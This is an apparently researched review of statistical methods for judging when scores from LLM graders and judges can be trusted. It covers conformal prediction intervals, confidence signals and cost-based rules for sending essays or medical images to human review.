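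The team tested three judges, all now old models: GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The texts were news summaries (SummEval), dialogue summaries (DialSumm) and answers to reasoning problems (the four small ROSCOE datasets). Raters had scored each summary for consistency with the source, coherence, fluency and relevance.

Seven of the nine interval methods treat the rating as a number on a continuous scale. They include two forms of quantile regression and a method that gives more weight to calibration cases resembling the new one. Another of the seven, R2CCP, divides the scale into small bins, estimates how likely each bin is and keeps the most likely ones. The other two methods treat the ratings as ordered categories. The researchers split each dataset in half at random, calibrated on one half and tested on the other, and repeated this with 30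 random seeds.

### Widths on a scale from 1 to 5

The table gives the average width and coverage of the intervals from R2CCP, which the authors think best balances the two. The target coverage was 90%, and the widest possible interval on this scale is 4.

| Task | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, consistency | 0.69 (91%) | 0.69 (90%) | 0.61 (91%) |
| SummEval, fluency | 0.92 (89%) | 0.89 (90%) | 0.95 (90%) |
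| SummEval, relevance | 1.97 (90%) | 2.00 (90%) | 1.98 (90%) |
| SummEval, coherence | 2.62 (90%) | 2.30 (90%) | 2.44 (90%) |
| DialSumm, consistency | 1.84 (90%) | 1.86 (89%) | 1.74 (90%) |
| DialSumm, coherence | 1.63 (90%) | 1.31 (90%) | 1.41 (90%) |
| ROSCOE, commonsense questions | 2.96 (86%) | 2.94 (87%) | 2.90 (85%) |
| ROSCOE, maths problems | 2.15 (85%) | 1.88 (85%) | 2.00 (87%) |

On the news summaries, the method performs as claimed. Across all seven continuous methods, interval widths range from about 0.6 to 1.3 for consistency and from 2.1 to 2.9 for coherence. An interval 0.69 wide estimates the human rating fairly precisely. An interval 2.62 wide and centred on 3 runs from 1.7 to 4.3, which excludes only terrible and excellent summaries, so it is too wide to justify skipping human review.

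On the dialogue summaries, the consistency intervals are wider than the coherence ones, the reverse of the earlier result, so judges aren't always more reliable on consistency. A width measured on one kind of text is a poor guide to the width on another, even when the criterion has the same name, so these results can't be used to predict how wide the intervals would be for school essays.

Some methods produced narrower intervals but missed the human rating more often. With Qwen as the judge, CHR's intervals for coherence averaged 2.14 wide, against 2.44 for R2CCP, but they contained the human rating only 81% of the time. The two category methods sometimes had very low coverage. With GPT-4o mini judging fluency, one of them covered the human rating just 13.7% of the time. That method builds its interval outwards from the judge's most probable rating, and GPT-4o mini's fluency scores were off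 by nearly two points on average.

Sheng and colleagues also noticed that many intervals narrowly missed the human rating. These ratings can take only certain values (whole numbers, or thirds when three raters' scores are averaged), so an interval that ends at 3.9 just misses a rating of 4. Their boundary adjustment moves each end to a nearby possible rating, so 4.6 to 4.9 becomes 4.67 to 5. This improved coverage in every setting. For coherence with GPT-4o mini, R2CCP's coverage rose from 90% to 93% with almost no change in average width.

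### The shortfall on reasoning problems

The results on ROSCOE are worse. With the prompt designed for reasoning tasks, R2CCP's coverage was between 84% and 88%, and CHR's fell as low as 69%. Standard quantile regression stayed above 90%, but its intervals had average widths of 3.0 to 3.8, which is most of the 1-to-5 scale. The boundary adjustment also helped here, bringing most of the R2CCP figures to around 90%, though the maths problems stayed at 87% to 89%.

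The paper suggests that coverage falls below 90% because the datasets are too small, with only about 100 calibration cases each, and shows that R2CCP's coverage rises towards 90% with more calibration data. Small datasets can't be the whole explanation, because the guarantee holds for any number of cases. With 100 cases, coverage would vary by several points between random splits, but the average over many splits should still be at least 90%. A change in the type of question can't explain the shortfall either, since a random split makes the two halves exchangeable.

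Something in the procedure must therefore break the conditions of the theorem. The models may have been trained on the same cases later used to measure their errors, since the paper describes only a two-way split, into calibration and test data. A model's errors are smaller on cases it was trained on than on new ones, especially when there are few cases. Kumar and colleagues, who follow the same protocol, do describe training a predictor on the calibration set, but they had nearly 2,900 calibration cases, and R2CCP reached its target. This explanation is only a guess, but whatever the cause, anyone who uses these intervals should measure coverage on fresh cases instead of relying on the theorem.

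### Using the midpoint as a better score

If an interval predicts the human rating, its midpoint might be a better score than the judge's own. On the summaries it was much better. For example, the average error for fluency with GPT-4o mini dropped from 1.98 points to 0.49. This judge was badly biased on fluency, and calibrating against human ratings removed most of the bias. The paper compares the midpoint with the judge's raw score and a probability-weighted average, neither of them corrected using human ratings, so an ordinary statistical correction might have done just as well.

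The paper reports similar findings for the reasoning problems, but its figures are mixed. With Qwen and the reasoning prompt, the midpoint was worse than the raw score on all four datasets, and on the maths problems the average error rose from 0.65 to 1.06. Very wide intervals probably explain part of this, because the midpoint of an interval from 1 to 5 is always 3, regardless of the answer's quality.

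The team also showed the judge the interval and asked it to reconsider. The judge mostly kept its original score, and accuracy barely changed.

### Essay scores with a set of possible marks

Karim, Wang and Yuan (2025) also applied conformal prediction to essays. In *Beyond the Score*, they trained open language models to score essays from three public collections, then calibrated them to 90% coverage. Their method returns a set of possible scores instead of a range. The set contains every score whose error is below the calibrated cut-off. The error is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to that score, a measure that the survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes as a common and natural choice.

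On school essays marked from 2 to 12, coverage was 91%, and the average set contained 2.7 to 3.5 of the eleven possible marks. The models' single best guess was right only 50% to 54% of the time. On the TOEFL English test, marked low, medium or high, coverage was 89%, and the average set contained 1.3 marks.

The third collection, from a Cambridge English exam, shows that coverage is a poor measure of a scorer's quality. The researchers reduced the exam's 40-point scale to three bands. One model reached 95% coverage, the highest in the study, but it agreed poorly with human raters, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.16. Its coverage was high because its prediction sets contained 2.3 of the three bands on average, and a set with all three always includes the correct one.

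Karim and colleagues suggest treating a set with a single mark as a sign of high certainty and sending larger sets to a person, which is almost the same as the proposal about narrow intervals. They had not yet tried their approach with teachers.

### Combining several judges

A single judge's interval depends on which judge is used. *Robust Conformal Consensus*, from September 2026, tries to fix this by combining all three of Sheng and colleagues' judges on the same datasets. The method takes a weighted average of the lower ends of the judges' intervals and another of the upper ends, giving more weight to a judge that has usually agreed with the others. Averaging doesn't guarantee coverage, so the last step checks the averaged interval against a separate 10% of the data and moves both ends by whatever amount is needed to restore 90% coverage.

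The paper says the combination is more robust, which is true in the limited sense that it protects a user who might otherwise have picked the worst judge. With CHR on the commonsense questions, coverage was 74.0% for the combination, 72.7% for Qwen alone and 76.5% for DeepSeek alone. The combined results are mostly close to the average of the three single-judge results, in both coverage and width. That helps when nobody knows in advance which judge is worst, but a user who can test all three on labelled cases would often do better to pick the best one.

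The low coverage figures are also hard to explain, because the method's final step should bring coverage to 90% on average, even if the original intervals were much too narrow. The paper reports 71.4% for CHR on one of the reasoning datasets. Either the experiments did not apply that step as the paper describes it, or something else went wrong.

The weights are also a worry because a judge gets more weight for agreeing with the other judges, not with people. If two judges share a bias, they will outweigh a third that is right. This is a realistic risk, since the three models that marked British psychology assignments erred in the same direction far more often than expected by chance.

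Kumar and colleagues combined judges differently, by feeding the rating probabilities from three models into one calibration. The average interval width was 3.14, compared with 2.85 for the best single model. The weaker judges seem to have added more noise than information.

### What makes an interval wide

A school might send an essay to a teacher because its score has a wide prediction interval. Whether that helps depends on why the interval is wide, which the school can't tell from the width alone.

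Sometimes people disagree about the text too. Researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it comes from variation in the thing being predicted, so a better model would not remove it. Sheng and colleagues measured it by picking one of the three human ratings at random and building a fixed-width interval around it to predict the average of all three. For coherence on the news summaries, this human-based interval was 2.0 points wide, while the judges' intervals were 2.2 to 2.7 points wide. The comparison favors the human-based interval, because the rating it is built around makes up a third of the average. Even so, much of the width on coherence seems to remain whoever does the rating. Sending such a text to several readers would therefore help more than sending it to one, whose score would be nearly as uncertain as the score it replaced.

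In other cases, people agree but the model can't do the task. This is epistemic uncertainty. It comes from a lack of knowledge, so a better model or more data could reduce it. Kumar and colleagues found a clear case in a benchmark of image captions that several people had rated. Scores from one judge, LLaVA-Critic, had a correlation of 0.91 with the human ratings. Scores from Phi-4, a judge twice the size, had a correlation of 0.13 with the same ratings of the same captions, so the problem was the model, and a human reviewer would improve the scoring.

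The two causes are often hard to separate. LLaVA-Critic's intervals averaged 0.68 points on the captions but 3.05 on the mixed set of 14 image tasks, with the same method and 90% target. The authors attribute this to harder tasks and poorer human labels, since only one person had rated each answer in the mixed set. Both changed at once, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributed.

The third cause is too little calibration data. With nine cases and a 90% target, the formula uses the ninth smallest error, which is the largest one, so a single odd case sets the width for everybody. With eight cases, the formula needs a ninth error that doesn't exist, so the only safe interval is the whole scale. Widths can still be unstable with larger samples, especially when a method also has to estimate how the width should vary. On the ROSCOE maths problems, the average width with GPT-4o mini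 was 2.15, but its standard deviation across the 30 random splits was 1.09. For coherence on the much larger set of news summaries, the standard deviation was 0.15. A school that calibrated on 100 essays could get quite different widths from one that used another 100 essays from the same exam. The remedy is to label more essays, but reviewing the ones with wide intervals is an inefficient way to do it.

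### What the 90% refers to

There are two reasons why a 90% prediction interval from 3.67 to 4.33 does not mean that the score of 4 has a 90% chance of being right.

A prediction interval can contain the human rating even when the reported score is wrong. For example, an essay might have a score of 3.6 and an interval from 2.7 to 4.5. If the engine reports whole numbers, the student gets a 4. The raters might have given a 3, and the interval would still count as a success. If 4 is the pass mark, the interval includes both a pass and a fail.

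Second, the 90% describes the procedure and not the individual case. The survey of conformal prediction states the guarantee for a random test case, so it averages over easy and hard cases. Suppose half the essays in an exam are conventional and half are unusual. A method could cover 98% of the conventional essays and 82% of the unusual ones and still meet its 90% target. A student with an unusual essay would then face an 18% risk of a miss, nearly twice the stated 10%. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the guarantee as confidence in an individual case. Sheng and colleagues slip into that reading in their prompt asking a judge to reconsider its score, which said there was "approximately a 90% probability" that the expert's score was in the interval.

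Most methods of expressing confidence start with a prediction and then attach a confidence level to it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that conformal prediction instead fixes the confidence level first and adjusts the prediction to fit. An interval 0.72 points wide and one 2.88 points wide have the same 90% guarantee. The narrower interval is more precise, but the guarantee gives no reason to think it is more likely to contain the true score.

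In principle, a narrow interval could be much less likely than 90% to contain the true score, even if the method's overall coverage is 90%. On a 1-to-5 scale, a method could answer "1 to 5" for nine cases out of ten and give a single wrong score for the tenth. Its coverage would be exactly 90%, but all its narrow intervals would be wrong. No sensible method behaves like this, but the coverage guarantee doesn't exclude it, so a school that wants to release essays with narrow intervals without human review has to count the misses among those essays separately.

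## Other measures of a model's confidence

Interval width is one way to guess which scores are wrong. Researchers have also tried the probability a model assigns to its chosen score, agreement between repeated runs or different models, a confidence figure the model writes next to its score, and a second model trained on human scores. Any of these could replace interval width in a routing rule.

### Calibration and discrimination

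A confidence signal is calibrated if its confidence levels match how often the scores are right. For example, 80% of the scores given 80% confidence should match the human score. A signal discriminates if right scores tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Choosing which scores to route to human review requires discrimination, which calibration doesn't guarantee.

Suppose software scores 100 essays, and 80 of its scores match the trained raters' scores. The table compares three invented confidence signals for the same essays.

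| Signal | Confidence | Scores that match |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for all 100 essays | 80 of 100 |
| B | 90% for 80 essays, 40% for the other 20 | 72 of 80, and 8 of 20 |
| C | 60% for the same 80 essays, 10% for the other 20 | 72 of 80, and 8 of 20 |

Signal A is perfectly calibrated, but a school that used it would have to release every essay or review every essay. Signal B is also perfectly calibrated, and sending its 20 low-confidence essays to a person catches 12 of the 20 wrong scores and cuts the error rate among released essays from 20% to 10%. Signal C is badly calibrated, but its lowest-confidence essays are the same 20, so it works as well as B for choosing which essays to review. With enough human-scored essays, the school could also learn that C's "60%" really means 90%, but no correction of that kind can help A.

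Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The ECE is 0 for A and B and 0.30 for C. They measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right score has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B and C.

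The difference also appears in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost equal calibration errors for stated confidence (0.036), agreement across repeated runs (0.043) and a signal from inside the model (0.037), though the signals were tested on different questions. But accuracy varied much more with confidence for repeated runs than for stated confidence. Resolution, which measures this variation, was more than twice as high for repeated runs. So a vendor that advertises only a low calibration error has not shown that its signal can select cases.

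A confidence measure with moderate discrimination can still flag many correct answers as doubtful. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) found that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. In a scoring system, people would have to review those correct answers along with the wrong ones. The paper also cites a best AUROC of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, which is only a little better.

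### The probability of the chosen score

The probability that a language model assigns to its chosen score takes almost no effort to record and requires no human labels, but some providers don't make it available. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) notes that Anthropic's API does not provide these probabilities and that OpenAI disables them for reasoning models. Schools that want them may have to run an open model themselves.

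The probabilities can also be high whether or not the score is right. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, report that models they had trained to grade short answers gave confidence near 0.99 even to wrong grades. The researchers used temperature scaling, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme by dividing their logarithms by a single number chosen using human-graded answers. This can repair calibration, but if there are only two possible grades, it cannot change the ranking of cases, so it does not improve discrimination.

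After this correction and a round of retraining, their system accepted 35% of 131 answers from a data-mining course. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.88 for the accepted answers and 0.54 for the rest, a large difference but one based on only about 46 accepted answers. On primary school science questions, QWK for the accepted answers was 0.76, 0.41 and 0.72 in three successive rounds, so a threshold that worked in one round gave poor results in the next.

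Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* that a model's grade is already determined by the time the model writes it. The probability would then mostly reflect how predictable the next word is, which could explain weak results from this signal.

### Agreement across runs and models

A school can also run the same essay through a model several times, with some randomness, and count how often the score stays the same. This requires no labels or special access, but ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. Repetition can reveal scores that depend on chance, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

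Corsi and colleagues had their three models mark 165 of the undergraduate assignments five times each. The gap between the highest and lowest mark for an assignment averaged 0.11 points for Claude, 0.02 for Gemini and 1.54 for GPT. Each model's average error against staff marks in the main test was above 7 points. The researchers used the least random setting. Another setting might have produced more variation, but at this one repeated marking revealed almost none of the error.

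Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They asked three LLM judges about the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors had been independent.

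Another approach is to alter the input slightly. In *Confidence-Aware Automated Assessment of Student-Drawn Scientific Models*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 3,576 drawings in which middle school students explained things like why butter melts. Experts had placed each drawing at one of three levels. The team trained an image model for each of the six questions, gave it 20 altered copies of each drawing (cropped or rotated, for example) and averaged the probabilities it assigned to each level. The confidence score was the average for the chosen level. This method requires access to the model's probabilities and several hundred labelled drawings per question.

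Averaging only the more decisive three-quarters of the copies raised accuracy from 76.6% to 78.9%. Across the proficiency levels, average confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.65. This correlation compares groups of drawings, so it shows that the model was more confident about the kinds of drawing it scored more accurately, but not that confidence could be used to identify wrong scores within a group. Fang and colleagues propose sending low-confidence drawings to teachers, but their paper gives no error rate for the drawings that teachers wouldn't review.

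### Confidence that the model states

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any language model, needs no extra calls, and requires labelled cases only to check the number and choose a cut-off. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether the number is useful.

Burleigh, who works at Khan Academy, tested models' stated confidence on conversations in which a chatbot asked high-school students to explain their maths. Models had to decide whether a student had met a particular criterion in 2,100 cases, each of which three experts had judged. A small model gave a verdict and then the probability, from 0 to 100, that its verdict was correct. If that number was below a threshold, the verdict of a larger model from the same company was used instead, an arrangement called a cascade. The table gives agreement with the experts'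 majority as kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Small model | AUROC | Different confidence values used | Sent to larger model | Kappa: small model alone | Kappa: cascade | Kappa: larger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 13 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.757 | 36 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 3 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 |

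Claude Haiku's confidence was clearly informative, and its cascade came close to the larger model's agreement at 76% lower cost. Gemini's confidence resembled signal A in the invented example, because Gemini used only three values and gave nearly every verdict a confidence close to 100%.

These results are stronger evidence for using the cascade to save money on computing than for using it to skip human review. Haiku was wrong on about 174 decisions, and the cascade sent only 139 to the larger model, so at least about 35 errors stayed among the Haiku verdicts it kept. The actual number must have been higher, since Haiku got some of the 139 right. On those 139 decisions, the larger model reached a kappa of only 0.47.

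Corsi and colleagues tested their 27 marking prompts on 153 assignments and asked each model to rate its confidence in every mark from 0 to 100. This produced more than 4,100 ratings per model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a rating of 62 in more than half of cases, Gemini 3 Flash gave 85 in 47%, and GPT-5.4 gave 78 in 39%.

Errors were not smaller when confidence was higher. The correlation between confidence and the size of the error was −0.001 for Claude, 0.049 for Gemini and 0.113 for GPT, so for the last two, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors. A university that released only the marks with the highest confidence would have done no better than one that picked marks at random. The researchers left the confidence figures out of their main analysis.

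### Model, task or prompt

The choice of model matters. Burleigh gave all three small models the same decisions and the same request for confidence, and AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. But the model's maker can't explain the whole conflict, because one Claude model had the best signal in one study and another had a useless one in the other.

The prompt may matter too. Burleigh's models wrote a short justification and a verdict before giving their confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that this order can make a large difference. On maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.50 when it gave its confidence before solving the problem and 0.79 when it gave it afterwards, though the gains for factual recall were modest. Corsi and colleagues' 27 prompts did not test different ways to ask about confidence, so a better question might have produced a better signal.

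The task is probably the larger part of the explanation. Burleigh's models made yes-or-no decisions on which the three experts agreed 90% of the time. When the experts were split, Claude Haiku's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.62 and Gemini's fell to 0.51. The university models chose among 17 or 32 permitted marks, and each assignment had one final staff mark. It is also unclear what "75% confident" means for a mark of 64, since an exact match is unlikely and a near miss may be good enough.

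Rao and Callison-Burch's results also suggest that the usefulness of confidence depends on the task. Confidence ranked errors usefully on six of their seven sets of texts rated on ordered levels. The exception was a set of essays by language learners, where AUROC was 0.52. Jev matched the human level on only 13% of those ratings, compared with 51% for a human rater. When a model nearly always errs in the same direction, there are few correct ratings for confidence to separate from the errors.

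The same thing may have happened with the university assignments. All three models pulled marks towards the middle, and an assignment's place on the staff's scale explained 62% to 69% of the variation in error. A model that gives a first-class essay 65 has no obvious evidence that this university's staff would give it 75. No study has varied the model, task and prompt together, so this explanation is a guess. Asking the same models Burleigh's confidence question about the same assignments would be an easy way to test part of it.

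### A second model trained on human scores

If the scoring model cannot identify the grades people would disagree with, a second model might be trained on human scores to do so. Cong and colleagues tested this approach on 4,562 answers to school science questions that people had marked correct or incorrect. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as the grader and recorded its stated confidence, the probability it assigned to its grade, and the agreement among its grades across several runs.

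They then trained a second model on a random tenth of the answers, about 456. It combined the three signals with the length of the answer and a measure of ambiguity. They measured ambiguity by grouping similarly worded answers and checking whether people had given the answers in each group the same grade. Lower is better for both measures in the table, ECE and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Unlike ECE, it also accounts for discrimination.

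| Signal | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.051 | 0.194 |
| Probability of the grade | 0.096 | 0.218 |
| Repeated runs | 0.029 | 0.186 |
| Second model, without ambiguity | 0.066 | 0.172 |
| Second model, with ambiguity | 0.044 | 0.138 |

Repeated runs had the lowest calibration error, but the full second model had the best Brier score and the highest AUROC. A school that chose its signal by calibration error alone would have wrongly picked repeated runs.

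The grader was right on 70.4% of all answers. After the second model set aside the least certain 40%, which people would have to grade, accuracy on the rest was about 90%. That is a large improvement, but about one in ten of the released grades would still be wrong.

The labelled tenth came from the same pool as the test answers. A new exam would probably need its own human-marked answers before the second model could be trusted, which reduces the saving.

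### Interval width compared with the other signals

No published study appears to compare the width of a conformal interval with other measures of confidence on the same essays or diagnoses. Sheng and colleagues criticise these other measures, citing earlier work that found token probabilities unstable, stated confidence too high and repeated runs expensive, but their experiments compare interval methods only with each other. Karim and colleagues judge their sets of possible marks by coverage, size and accuracy.

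The nearest comparison is in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), which studies using an LLM judge to pick the best of several answers. On 500 prompts, the judge wrote a 95% interval next to each score, and it also scored each answer five times. The researchers compared ways of choosing which quarter of the prompts to send to a more trusted scorer.

Choosing by the width of the interval achieved 26% of the best possible gain, compared with 5% for choosing by the gap between the judge's scores. Using the five repeated scores worked about as well as using the width. The intervals came directly from the judge's output and were not calibrated against human ratings, so the result provides little evidence about conformal intervals.

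The signals also overlap more than they seem to. The width of Sheng and colleagues' intervals comes from the judge's rating probabilities and past human ratings, so it is a kind of learned confidence and may share the strengths and weaknesses of Cong and colleagues' second model. To find out whether interval width selects cases better than the second model does, researchers could use each signal to choose the same share of the same human-scored essays to skip review, then count the wrong scores among those chosen.

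## Rules for sending a case to a human

A confidence signal ranks cases from those the software probably scored correctly to those it may well have got wrong. A school or hospital still has to decide where in that ranking human review should begin. That choice depends on whether it wants to limit wrong scores, wrong decisions or the total cost of errors and reviews.

### Coverage among the released essays

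Suppose an engine scores 1,000 essays and its prediction intervals have 90% coverage, so 900 intervals contain the raters' score and 100 miss it. The school releases the scores for the 800 essays with narrow intervals, and teachers re-read the other 200. The conformal guarantee doesn't limit how many of the misses fall in the released group, so all 100 could be there. Coverage in that group would then be 700 out of 800, or 87.5%, and the teachers would be re-reading 200 essays whose intervals were all correct.

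The possible drop in coverage, here from 90% to 87.5%, grows as the school releases fewer essays. If only 400 essays had narrow intervals, coverage among them could be as low as 75%. In general, when the overall miss rate is α and the school releases a share r of its essays, the miss rate among released essays can be as high as α/r. So a cautious school that releases only the essays with the narrowest intervals gets the weakest guarantee, which is probably the opposite of what it expects.

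The school needs to know the selective risk, which is the error rate among released cases only. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, defines it more broadly as the expected loss among accepted cases, so that serious errors can count for more. Papers on this subject also use "coverage" for the share of cases a system accepts. "Release rate" is a clearer name, since the coverage of intervals is unrelated. A stricter rule usually lowers both the selective risk and the release rate.

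The 87.5% is a worst case, and a good signal can do far better. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a language model answered 1,218 test prompts and got 7.3% of them wrong. Of the 975 answers with the highest confidence, only 25 (2.6%) were wrong, so the remaining fifth contained 64 of the 89 errors. The signal was the model's confidence rather than an interval's width, and the prompts were neither essays nor diagnoses, so a school can't assume that its own rule would achieve 2.6%. It would have to measure that rule's selective risk.

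### Narrow intervals that leave the result open

Interval width also doesn't depend on how the score will be used. If the pass mark is 3.5 and the school reviews any essay whose interval is more than one point wide, it will review some essays even when the whole interval is above the pass mark.

| Interval | Width | Width rule | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 to 3.8 | 0.6 | Release | Pass or fail |
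| 4.0 to 6.0 | 2.0 | Review | Pass |
| 1.0 to 2.8 | 1.8 | Review | Fail |
| 4.6 to 5.1 | 0.5 | Release | Pass |

In the top two rows, the width rule sends the wrong essay to a teacher. That essay would pass at any score in its interval, while the one the rule releases without review could pass or fail.

A cut-off rule would release an essay when its whole interval lies on one side of the pass mark. A released essay can get the wrong result only if its interval doesn't contain the raters' score. With 90% coverage, at most 10% of all essays, on average, would be released with the wrong result, though these errors could be a larger share of the released essays. Texas already uses a crude version of this rule, rescoring reading tests that fall within one point of the next performance level.

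The cut-off rule works best with a single cut-off. If the school reports whole-number scores from 1 to 6, there are five boundaries, and an interval a full point wide will nearly always contain one. As the number of boundaries grows, the rule acts more like a limit on interval width. If the essay score is only part of a total, the cut-off applies to the total, and an essay with an interval from 4 to 6 could decide whether the student passes the exam.

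### When review is worth its cost

The cut-off rule treats a wrong pass and a wrong fail as equally bad and ignores the cost of a review. Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, instead compares the expected loss from releasing a case with the expected loss from reviewing it.

Let p be the probability that the automated result is wrong, and L the loss if a wrong result stands. Releasing the case has an expected loss of pL. A review costs c, and because reviewers make mistakes too, it corrects only a share s of the wrong results. The expected loss after review is c + (1 − s)pL. Review is therefore worthwhile when

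pL > c + (1 − s)pL, or s × p × L > c

The left side of the shorter version, psL > c, is the expected loss that review would avoid. Dividing both sides by sL gives a threshold for the probability of error, so a case should go to a human when p > c/(sL).

Chow's original rule is the special case in which reviewers are always right and every error costs 1. An example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses a review cost of 0.2. At that cost, software should report "positive" when the probability of a positive is above 0.8, "negative" when it is below 0.2, and send everything in between to a reviewer. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the review cost can differ from case to case, as it would if some essays took longer to read. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper,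 includes the errors that remain after review, as the formula above does.

By the same reasoning, a limit on interval width is a sensible trigger for review when a one-point error matters equally everywhere on the scale. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the engine's score and the raters' score. If the engine reports its best estimate, the expected loss from releasing an essay without review is the variance of the raters' score for essays like it. Review is therefore worthwhile when this variance is high, and those essays tend to have wide intervals. A width limit makes much less sense when nearly all the consequences depend on whether the score reaches a pass mark.

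### A missed cancer and an essay grade

All the money amounts below are invented, and real ones would be contentious.

Suppose a clinic's software has not flagged a mammogram, and the clinic is deciding whether a radiologist should read it. The reading costs $10. Radiologists also recall some healthy women, so suppose this happens to 3% of them at a cost of $500 each, which adds about $15 per reading. A missed cancer counts as a loss of $100,000, and the radiologist would find 80% of the cancers the software missed. Review is worthwhile when

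p > $25 / (0.8 × $100,000), or about 1 in 3,200

In the earlier example of 10,000 women, 20 of the 9,425 women with unflagged images had cancer, or about 1 in 470. At that risk, reading an image costs $25 and avoids an expected loss of about $170. So even though 99.8% of the unflagged results are correct, the clinic should have a radiologist read those images unless it can identify women whose risk is several times lower than the group's average.

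The conclusion depends heavily on the value placed on a missed cancer. At $10,000, the threshold would be 1 in 320, and the clinic could release the average unflagged image. A hospital that adopts a confidence threshold implicitly chooses this value, even if nobody there discusses it.

Suppose an engine gives an essay 3.7, just above the pass mark, and there is a 30% chance that the raters would have failed it. A second reading costs $4 and corrects 80% of wrong results. A student who wrongly passes misses some help, which the school counts as a $100 loss. Review avoids an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.30 × $100, or $24, which is more than it costs, so the essay should go to a teacher. The school can release a pass without a second reading when the chance of error is below $4/(0.8 × $100), or 5%.

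If a wrong fail costs $200, because the student has to attend remedial classes, the limit for releasing a fail is $4/$160, or 2.5%. If the test has almost no consequences and a wrong pass costs only $10, the limit for a pass rises to 50%. Reviewing a pass would then never be worthwhile, because a pass that is more likely wrong than right should have been a fail.

The school can build these limits into the interval. For the test with the $100 and $200 losses, the raters' score should have a 5% chance of falling below the lower end and a 2.5% chance of exceeding the upper end. The school then releases every essay whose interval does not contain the pass mark. Asymmetric quantile regression, one of the methods that Sheng and colleagues tested, allows separate miss rates at the two ends. But conformal calibration makes those rates correct only on average, and the cost rule requires them to be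 correct for each essay.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) makes the same objection to Chow's rule in general: it is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which never happens in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* argues, however, that applying the rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold a probability is on. If the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. This helps much more with essays, where the thresholds are a few per cent, than with the mammograms. Among 10,000 women with a risk of 1 in 3,200, about three have cancer, so a clinic would need a very large number of past cases to tell whether a group was below the threshold.

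### Certifying a threshold on held-out cases

A school can also pick a confidence threshold, apply it to essays that people have already scored, and count the errors among the essays it would have released. This approach doesn't require each probability to be correct. Like calibration cases, the essays must not have been used to develop the engine or the confidence signal.

Cong and colleagues describe an earlier short-answer grader whose threshold was set on a development dataset to limit scoring errors. Another chose the threshold that maximised Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. That is a reasonable way to balance two kinds of mistake, but it doesn't target a particular error rate among released answers.

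Even a threshold that aims at the right error rate can be lucky on the held-out sample. The usual protection is an upper confidence bound. If k of the n released essays are wrong, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the largest true error rate R at which k or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ:

upper bound = largest R such that P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Suppose the school wants to be 95% sure that no more than 5% of its released essays are wrong, so δ is 0.05.

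| Held-out essays released | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 4.8% |

Only the threshold in the last row is acceptable. All three thresholds have observed error rates well under 5%, so a school that looked only at those rates would have accepted all three.

The risk of choosing an unsafe threshold can grow if the school tries 20 thresholds and keeps the one that releases the most essays. Each unsafe threshold has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes can be much higher. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, which here gives 0.25% for each. With this correction, 12 errors in 400 give an upper bound of about 6.3%, so the threshold that passed in the table now fails.

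Fixed-sequence testing is usually less conservative than the Bonferroni correction. The school decides on an order in advance, normally from the strictest threshold to the loosest, tests each one at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. It can end up with an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5%. If the first threshold tested releases only ten essays, it will fail even if all ten scores are right, because ten essays can't rule out a 5% error rate, and the school will then release nothing. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) sets out both the Bonferroni correction and a third option, choosing the threshold on one set of cases and certifying it on another.

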